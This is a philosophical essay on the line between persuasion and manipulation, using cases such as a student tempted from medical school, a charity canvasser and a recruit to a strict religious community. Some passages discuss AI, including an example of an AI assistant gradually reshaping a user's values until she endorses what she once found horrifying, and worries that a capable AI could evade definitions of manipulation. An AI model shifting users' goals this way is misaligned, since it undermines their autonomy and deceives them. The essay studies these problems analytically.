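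Suppose that she loses a place at medical school because of this and ends up running a garden centre. She would have been a good surgeon, but anxious and exhausted, and she is happier at the garden centre. The route claim implies that her friend manipulated her and that her father, who talked about the operations she would perform at forty, was persuading her. We can't use the interests claim to judge the friend until we know what makes a life go well, and philosophers usually distinguish three kinds of answer.

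Hedonists think that only pleasure is good for a person in itself, and only pain or suffering is bad. On this view, the student had a wonderful summer and will have a more pleasant life, so her friend did her a favour. The best-known objection is Nozick's experience machine, which would give people a lifetime of blissful illusions. Many people wouldn't plug themselves in, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel.

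On desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. The student wanted to be a surgeon more than anything, so her friend seems to have harmed her. But she will acquire new desires, and if we add up all the desires she satisfies over her life, she may do quite well at the garden centre. Some desire theorists give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, which favors surgery for as long as she still wants it. Others count only what she would want if she were fully informed. On that view, if she would drop the goal on learning what a surgeon's weeks are like, her friend helped her. This leaves open whether the goal has less authority because her father shaped it.

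Objective-list theorists think that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Typical lists include achievement, knowledge, friendship and pleasure, and some include autonomy. Surgery offers more achievement and knowledge, while the summer and the garden centre may offer more friendship, pleasure and autonomy. Which is better for the person depends on how much each of these goods counts. Critics find it hard to believe that something can be good for a person who feels no attraction to it.

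| | As described | If she would have loved being a surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | The friend helped her | The friend harmed her, unless the summer made up for it |
| Desires she has now | The friend harmed her | The friend harmed her |
| Desires she would have if fully informed | The friend helped her, if she would give up the goal | The friend harmed her |
| Objective list that stresses achievement | The friend harmed her | The friend harmed her |
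| Objective list that stresses friendship and pleasure | The friend probably helped her | Depends on how much the summer added |

We can judge most everyday cases without a theory of well-being. If Frank starts drinking again, he will probably be miserable, lose what he most wants, and damage his health and friendships, so all three kinds of theory imply that the co-worker is in the wrong. The theories conflict when people's goals don't suit them, which is also when it matters most whether we defer to those goals.

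### What an influencer can know

The friend at the lake doesn't know how the student's life would have gone as a surgeon. The most obvious evidence is what the student says she wants, but she may have said it mainly in front of her father, or so often that she stopped thinking about it.

People also guess at goals that nobody has stated. Vosgerau and colleagues reviewed 291 experiments on self-control and food, and found that in almost two-thirds of them, the researchers assumed participants felt a conflict between immediate taste and later health. They then asked 413 people about a man choosing dessert. Of those who read that he had chosen chocolate cake over fruit salad, 61.5 percent thought he wouldn't see this as a failure of self-control. They knew nothing about his goals, so this doesn't show how often people regret eating cake. But if researchers who study self-control are too quick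 to assume that eating dessert is a lapse, friends probably are too.

Precommitments are better evidence, because people give something up to make them, but they don't always favor prudence. In research by Kivetz and Itamar Simonson, some people chose a luxury as a reward over cash of equal or greater value, explaining that they would only have spent the cash on necessities. Restrictions may also fail to do what people hope. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch's research suggested that deadlines reduce procrastination and improve people's work, but *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026) did not reproduce the results of one of their main studies. And like the Russian nobleman's document, a precommitment shows what someone wanted when they made it. If the student paid a deposit on her laboratory place while her father watched, the deposit may show mainly what he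 wanted.

Past regrets come from people who know how things turned out, which seems to make them a more promising guide still. But they change over time, so an influencer can get a particular answer by choosing when to ask. Chun, Park and Thomas (2019), in *Cold Anticipated Regret versus Hot Experienced Regret*, found that just after eating something unhealthy, people feel less regret than they had expected to, and less than they feel later. If Kivetz and Keinan are right, regret about indulging may then fade again over the years, while regret about holding back grows.

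Asking someone about regret can also influence her choice. The friend at the lake could say, "When you're forty, will you remember the laboratory or this summer?" Asking the student to take a long view of her life looks like persuasion under the route claim, and the lottery experiment suggests that it could make the student more likely to choose the lake. The father could ask how she'll feel in September when her classmates compare their summers, appealing to a much nearer feeling to support a much more distant goal.

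A friend who really wanted to know would ask the student on an ordinary day in March, when the father was out of the room and the lake was still frozen. She would ask how the student expected to feel in September and at forty, and which of those feelings the student thought she should trust. If the student couldn't say, the friend would have a reason to give her time to think, not to wait for the hottest day of her exams.

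## What if the influence changes the goals themselves?

The student at the lake wanted to be a surgeon because her father had encouraged her for years to want it. If we judge his influence by whether it served her goals, we would rate it very highly, because he gave her the goal. This is a problem for both claims, because the route claim refers to the target's long-term goals, and on many theories of well-being a person's long-term interests also depend on those goals. One way to avoid this problem is to ask how the target feels afterwards.

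### Will they regret it?

Some people say that influence is manipulative if the influencer knows the target will regret what they did. By this test, Frank's co-worker is a manipulator if he can guess how Frank will feel the next morning, but the friend with the milkshake is not. The test is rather harsh on a host who can foresee that a guest will wish she had refused the cookie, but in other cases it seems too lenient.

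In 2010 a former charity canvasser described online his last day in the job. A distraught woman answered the door, and he handed her photographs of children in poor countries. She gave them back, saying she had been crying all day and couldn't look at them. He could see how to get her to sponsor a child anyway. He would ask what had happened, hold her while she cried, tell her that helping a boy in Ecuador would prove she still had the strength to save a life, and send her to fetch her credit card. He was sure she would thank him and feel better that night, but he apologised and left.

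If he was right about her feelings, his plan passes the regret test. Yet it looks like clear manipulation, because he would have comforted her to get a donation, just after she had asked him to stop.

Readers of the story disagreed about whether he should have left. One accused him of selfishness, for caring more about his own honesty than about the woman and the child he could have helped. This objection would be stronger if he'd had no other way to help, but he could have left a leaflet. Another reader thought what mattered was that she had tried to withdraw her consent and was too upset to shut the door. That seems a better explanation, and it doesn't depend on how she would have felt the next day.

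We could improve the test by asking about the influence as well as the choice. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, points out that someone may be glad of a choice but not of being nudged into it by another person, because they want to be the author of their own life. The grieving woman might have been happy to sponsor the boy but angry to learn what the stranger was thinking about while he held her.

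However, an influencer can also shape how people feel afterwards. Another reader of the canvasser's story pointed out that marketers plan for buyer's remorse, mostly by giving customers arguments they can use on their spouses and colleagues. A woman who still likes her new sofa after a month may like it because it is comfortable, or because the salesman told her what to say to her husband. In the second case, we can learn little from her approval about whether he manipulated her, because he helped produce it.

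*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a similar example, in which an AI assistant influences a user called Alice until she eats unhealthily without guilt. She then tells it to ignore her earlier requests and help her order fast food. Alice now endorses the assistant's influence, but beforehand she might have found the outcome horrifying and called the influence manipulative.

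### Four standards

The regret test relies on the goals and attitudes the target has after being influenced. We could instead use the goals she had before, those she would have had without the influence, or those she would endorse with full information.

Suppose a woman of 22 moves to a city where she knows nobody. She is training to be an architect and rings her parents most evenings. A colleague invites her to supper with his strict religious community, and she likes the people. Within a year she has moved into their house, given up architecture, started handing over most of her wages, and stopped ringing her parents, whom the community regards as a bad influence. She is cheerful and says she would never go back.

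She changed gradually, over many evenings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes love as similarly gradual, since one smile at a new acquaintance or one coffee together doesn't transform anyone.

If we judge by the goals she held before, the colleague manipulated her, because he led her away from her career and her parents. Many people would agree. But by the same standard, honest influence that changes someone's goals for the better would also be manipulation. Imagine a planter's son in the 1830s who expects to inherit the family plantation. He hears a man who has escaped from slavery speak about his life, joins the abolitionists, and loses both his inheritance and his family. He abandoned his earlier goals too, but it would be absurd to say that the speaker manipulated him. Most people also want to keep learning what is worth caring about, so their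 present goals leave room for some new ones.

The colleague did nothing wrong if we judge him by the goals she holds afterwards. This standard has the opposite fault, because the more thoroughly someone changes a person's mind, the more that person will approve of the change. Steven Byrnes remarks that a brainwashed person would by definition be happy to have been brainwashed. The verdict could also change long after the colleague has finished. If she leaves after three years and is bitter about it, he would count as a manipulator, though his actions would be the same.

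The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has shown that being glad afterwards can be a poor reason for a choice even when nobody has influenced the person. In one of her examples, which Pettigrew retells, Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child she has so much that she wouldn't exchange that child for any other. She should still wait, even though she would be glad afterwards if she didn't.

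The third standard compares the woman's goals with the ones she would have had if her colleague had left her alone. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, has proposed something like this as a stopgap for AI systems. His proposal would penalize an AI for moving a person's values away from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms admits that this would discourage an AI from talking about the history of philosophy, even when the person would welcome the effect on their values.

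As a general account of manipulation, this standard is as unfavorable as the first to the man who spoke to the planter's son. Its result also depends on what would have happened without the influence. If a similar community two streets away would have recruited the woman that same month, then by this standard her colleague didn't manipulate her, because he made no difference to her goals. It also isn't clear why the goals she would have had without him should have special authority, since they came partly from her parents, her school and whoever else she happened to meet.

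The last standard does better. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) proposes that a statement is manipulative if it leads people away from choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Pettigrew reads Thaler and Sunstein's standard for nudges, "as judged by themselves", in a similar way. We imagine asking people for their judgment after the nudge, when they have unlimited time to reflect, all the relevant evidence, and no irrational habits of thought. The planter's son would presumably still side with the abolitionists under these conditions. The woman might leave the community if she learned that its leader was spending her wages on himself.

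But suppose the leader is honest and lives as simply as everyone else. Then what she would choose with full information depends on whether the community's religion is true. Her colleague thinks anyone who knew all the facts would join, and her parents think nobody would, so both sides can apply this standard sincerely and reach opposite verdicts.

They may also disagree about what counts as irrational. Pettigrew discusses whether a government may nudge someone to raise his pension contributions from £140 a month to £200. If he cares very little about his retired self, the answer depends on whether caring so little is irrational, and theorists dispute this. Pettigrew thinks we should nearly always use the target's own view of rationality, unless it was formed from misleading evidence. The woman now thinks it perfectly rational to trust her leader's revelations, but a year ago she didn't, so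 we have to choose between her earlier and later views of rationality as well as her earlier and later goals.

There may not even be a fact about what she would choose. Hausman (2022) objects in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that Thaler and Sunstein's appeal to people's "purified" preferences is inconsistent with behavioral economists' finding that people don't have a stable ranking of their options. Byrnes also wonders whether someone reflecting for an unlimited time would go mad, and what proportion of people would arrive at the truth. The order in which people learn things may matter too. If the woman hears about the community's kindness to the dying before she hears how it treats members who leave, she may end up with a different view than if she heard them in the opposite order.

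### Choices that change the person

Even unlimited information might not be enough, for another reason. The philosopher L. A. Paul writes about transformative experiences, which change a person's core values and teach them something they could learn only by having the experience. Becoming a parent is the usual example. The woman could read a hundred accounts of religious life without knowing what it would be like for her, or how much she would care about it once she was living it.

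Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that the standard in their title doesn't give a single answer for such choices, because people might be happy either way. If the woman had stayed in architecture, she would probably have been glad of that too. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, had already distinguished these cases from ones where a nudge helps people get what they clearly wanted beforehand.

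One might require approval both before and after. This would protect the woman if, at the start, she would have refused to join the community. Pettigrew uses two imaginary people deciding whether to adopt a child to show that even this isn't enough. The numbers are the value each person places on the two lives.

| | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before the decision | 12 | 8 |
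| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, before the decision | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The Unhappy Parent prefers adopting a child both before and after doing so, and would therefore approve at both times of a nudge towards adoption. But after adopting, they value life as a parent at only 12. If they hadn't adopted, their values would have stayed the same, and they would have gone on valuing a childless life at 120, with only slight regret.

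Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a collection of past, present and future selves, and to have the present self choose on behalf of them all, much as the head of an organisation chooses for members who disagree. The value of each possible life is a weighted average of how much the selves in that life would value it. Suppose the present self counts for three-quarters and the future self for one-quarter. For the Unhappy Parent, adopting is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, less than the 120 for not adopting, so the nudge is wrong. For the Happy Parent, adopting is worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, compared with 12 for not adopting. Pettigrew therefore thinks a government could legitimately nudge the Happy Parent to adopt, provided the averages still favoured adopting afterwards, which they would.

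This handles the Unhappy Parent well, but the result for the Happy Parent depends heavily on how strong the new values are. Adopting ranks higher as long as the future self counts for more than one-thirtieth of the total. This may be acceptable for parenthood, but it is worrying when an influencer can decide how strong the new values will be.

Suppose the woman initially values her life as an architect at 12 and life in the community at 2. If joining would make her value the community at 20, the weighted average is ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 20 = 6.5, which is below 12, so recruiting her is wrong. If the community inspired more devotion and would make her value it at 200, the average is 51.5, and recruiting her is acceptable. A recruiter could therefore pass the test by making her a fanatic.

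Pettigrew's view offers some protection against this. It lets people give no weight to a future self whose values they find morally abhorrent, and less weight to one they don't recognise as themselves. If the woman now thinks it would be wicked to abandon her parents, she can ignore the convert who would do it. But if she merely finds the convert's values strange, she has to give that self some weight, and in the second example anything above about 5 percent is enough.

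Pettigrew also designed the test for governments, and thinks they will rarely know enough to satisfy it. Many people have never decided how much their future selves should count. He thinks a government may nudge such a person only if it has strong evidence that they would decide in favor of the nudge. Otherwise it would be shaping its citizens' goals, which Pettigrew objects to because of the power it has over them. His objection doesn't require people to choose all their own goals, which nobody does. The same objection seems to apply to a community that controls a member's housing, income and friendships, but much less to a colleague who only invited her to supper.

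Paul thinks that people can reasonably choose a transformative experience partly to discover what it is like and who they will become. In the passage Rushton gives in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, even a choice that brings hardship offers this kind of revelation. This answer is attractive for someone making up her own mind, but promising people that they will find out who they could be is also an effective way to recruit them. Someone recruited this way can act on what she discovers only if she is still able to leave.

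Her parents may want to talk her out of joining. Some of the recent debate is about whether people have a right to "revelatory autonomy", roughly a right to find out for themselves who they will become. If there is such a right, it could count against the parents, but it should restrain the recruiter at least as much. In *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025) think that the idea behind this proposal is true and important, but that inventing a new right only obscures it.

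### Is there a line to find?

Byrnes suspects that the four standards fail because there is no principled line between good counsel and manipulation. He wants to design a future AI that could explain things to people without manipulating them, so he needs a definition exact enough that a very capable system couldn't evade it. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he considers several candidates and concludes that none is adequate.

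He starts from the fact that people don't have settled goals for the distant future. They work out what they want as they go along, and what other people tell them affects the result. So we can't define manipulation as leading people away from what they really want, because often they don't yet want anything definite.

Byrnes thinks that people intuitively solve this problem by asking where an action began. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, the action seems to begin with Bob's will rather than yours. This assumes that a person's will has no causes behind it, which Byrnes denies. Your desires come from your biology, upbringing and circumstances, including everything people have said to you. If we trace the woman's new faith back to her colleague, we can also trace her interest in architecture back to a teacher. Byrnes adds that people who become good at changing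 what others want usually go on thinking of it as inspiration or leadership. Dale Carnegie called it influence in the title of his book, *How to Win Friends and Influence People*.

One reader replied that we can describe deception without mentioning free will. Someone says false or misleading things, and the listener believes them and then acts in a way that suits the speaker. This is right, and it covers Bob and the button. It doesn't cover the harder case of a recruiter who says only what he believes and changes what the woman cares about.

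Other readers thought we can manage without a principled line. One suggested that people could tell an AI not to do anything they would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases for them to decide. People already do something like this for each other, as when the woman on the sofa said she hated being bribed. But people's judgement of what is manipulative can itself shift. The woman would have been appalled if someone had asked her at the start to give up her parents. Her colleague first asked her only to stay for prayers, then to come on Sundays too, then to miss one phone call, and by the time he asked her to give them up, she no longer saw anything wrong with it. Byrnes worries that an AI could gradually change a whole culture's idea of what is acceptable in the same way.

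Consent given in advance has a similar weakness. Another reader noted that quite a few people who agree to therapy or coaching later feel their therapist or coach manipulated them, even outside organisations that most of us would call cults.

Harms's reply to Byrnes separates what people ultimately value from their plans for getting it. Telling someone that a shop is closed changes her plan to go there, but not her values. Harms's stopgap would allow an AI to tell her this, but not to change how much she cares about pigs by telling her intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes had objected that even plain facts can change what a person wants, but after this reply he added a note that he might have overstated the problem. Another commenter, k polym, draws a similar line. In k polym's view, honesty is enough when someone is only improving your predictions, but they should get your explicit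 consent before changing your preferences, even if the change would benefit you. The commenter would probably agree to be made to enjoy salad more than burgers, but would want to be asked first.

This distinction explains why the pension adviser needs only to be honest, while someone who wants to make the client care less about money should be more careful. It is harder to apply to religion. If the woman always wanted to live as God wishes and now believes that God wants her in the community, only her plan has changed. But if she used to care about buildings and now cares about prayer, her values have changed. She may not know which description is correct. The stories about pigs are ambiguous too, since they could make someone care about something new or show her that pigs suffer in a way she already cared about. Requiring consent for every change of values would also be too strict between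 people. The warehouse owner, for example, would never have agreed to let his sister make him care about his former employee.

The most promising reply is that perhaps an adviser should give people relevant information without trying to bring about any particular conclusion. Byrnes agrees that this fits our intuitions well, but he rejects it for AI because a good explainer has to care whether the listener understands, notice confusions, and think of ways to clear them up. People's beliefs also affect what they want, so an AI that shapes their understanding indirectly shapes their goals.

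Another reader suggested that the AI could aim for people to fully understand the evidence and arguments, without aiming for them to accept the conclusion. Philosophy teachers often try to do this. It would still be difficult for the colleague, who may sincerely think that anyone who properly understood his faith would share it. He can't easily tell whether he is clearing up a confusion or wearing down a reasonable doubt.

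One commenter proposes a test that doesn't require neutrality: the outcome of counsel should depend on the person receiving it. An AI trying to make everyone like pink ponies would adapt its arguments to each listener, including one who hated horses, but we could predict the outcome without knowing anything about the listener. The test needs qualifying, because an arithmetic teacher wants every pupil to conclude that seven eights are fifty-six, and the commenter accepts that intelligent people given good advice will sometimes agree. But it works well for choices about how to live, where different lives suit different people.

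So we could ask whether the colleague has ever told anyone that the community wasn't for them. If he stresses friendship to the lonely, discipline to the disorganised and salvation to the frightened, and always concludes that they should move in, he isn't responding to what any of them needs. Catholic religious orders require newcomers to spend at least a year as novices before taking vows, and some novices go home. The year will probably change what a novice wants. The people training her may hope she stays, but they have to be ready to tell her that she shouldn't.
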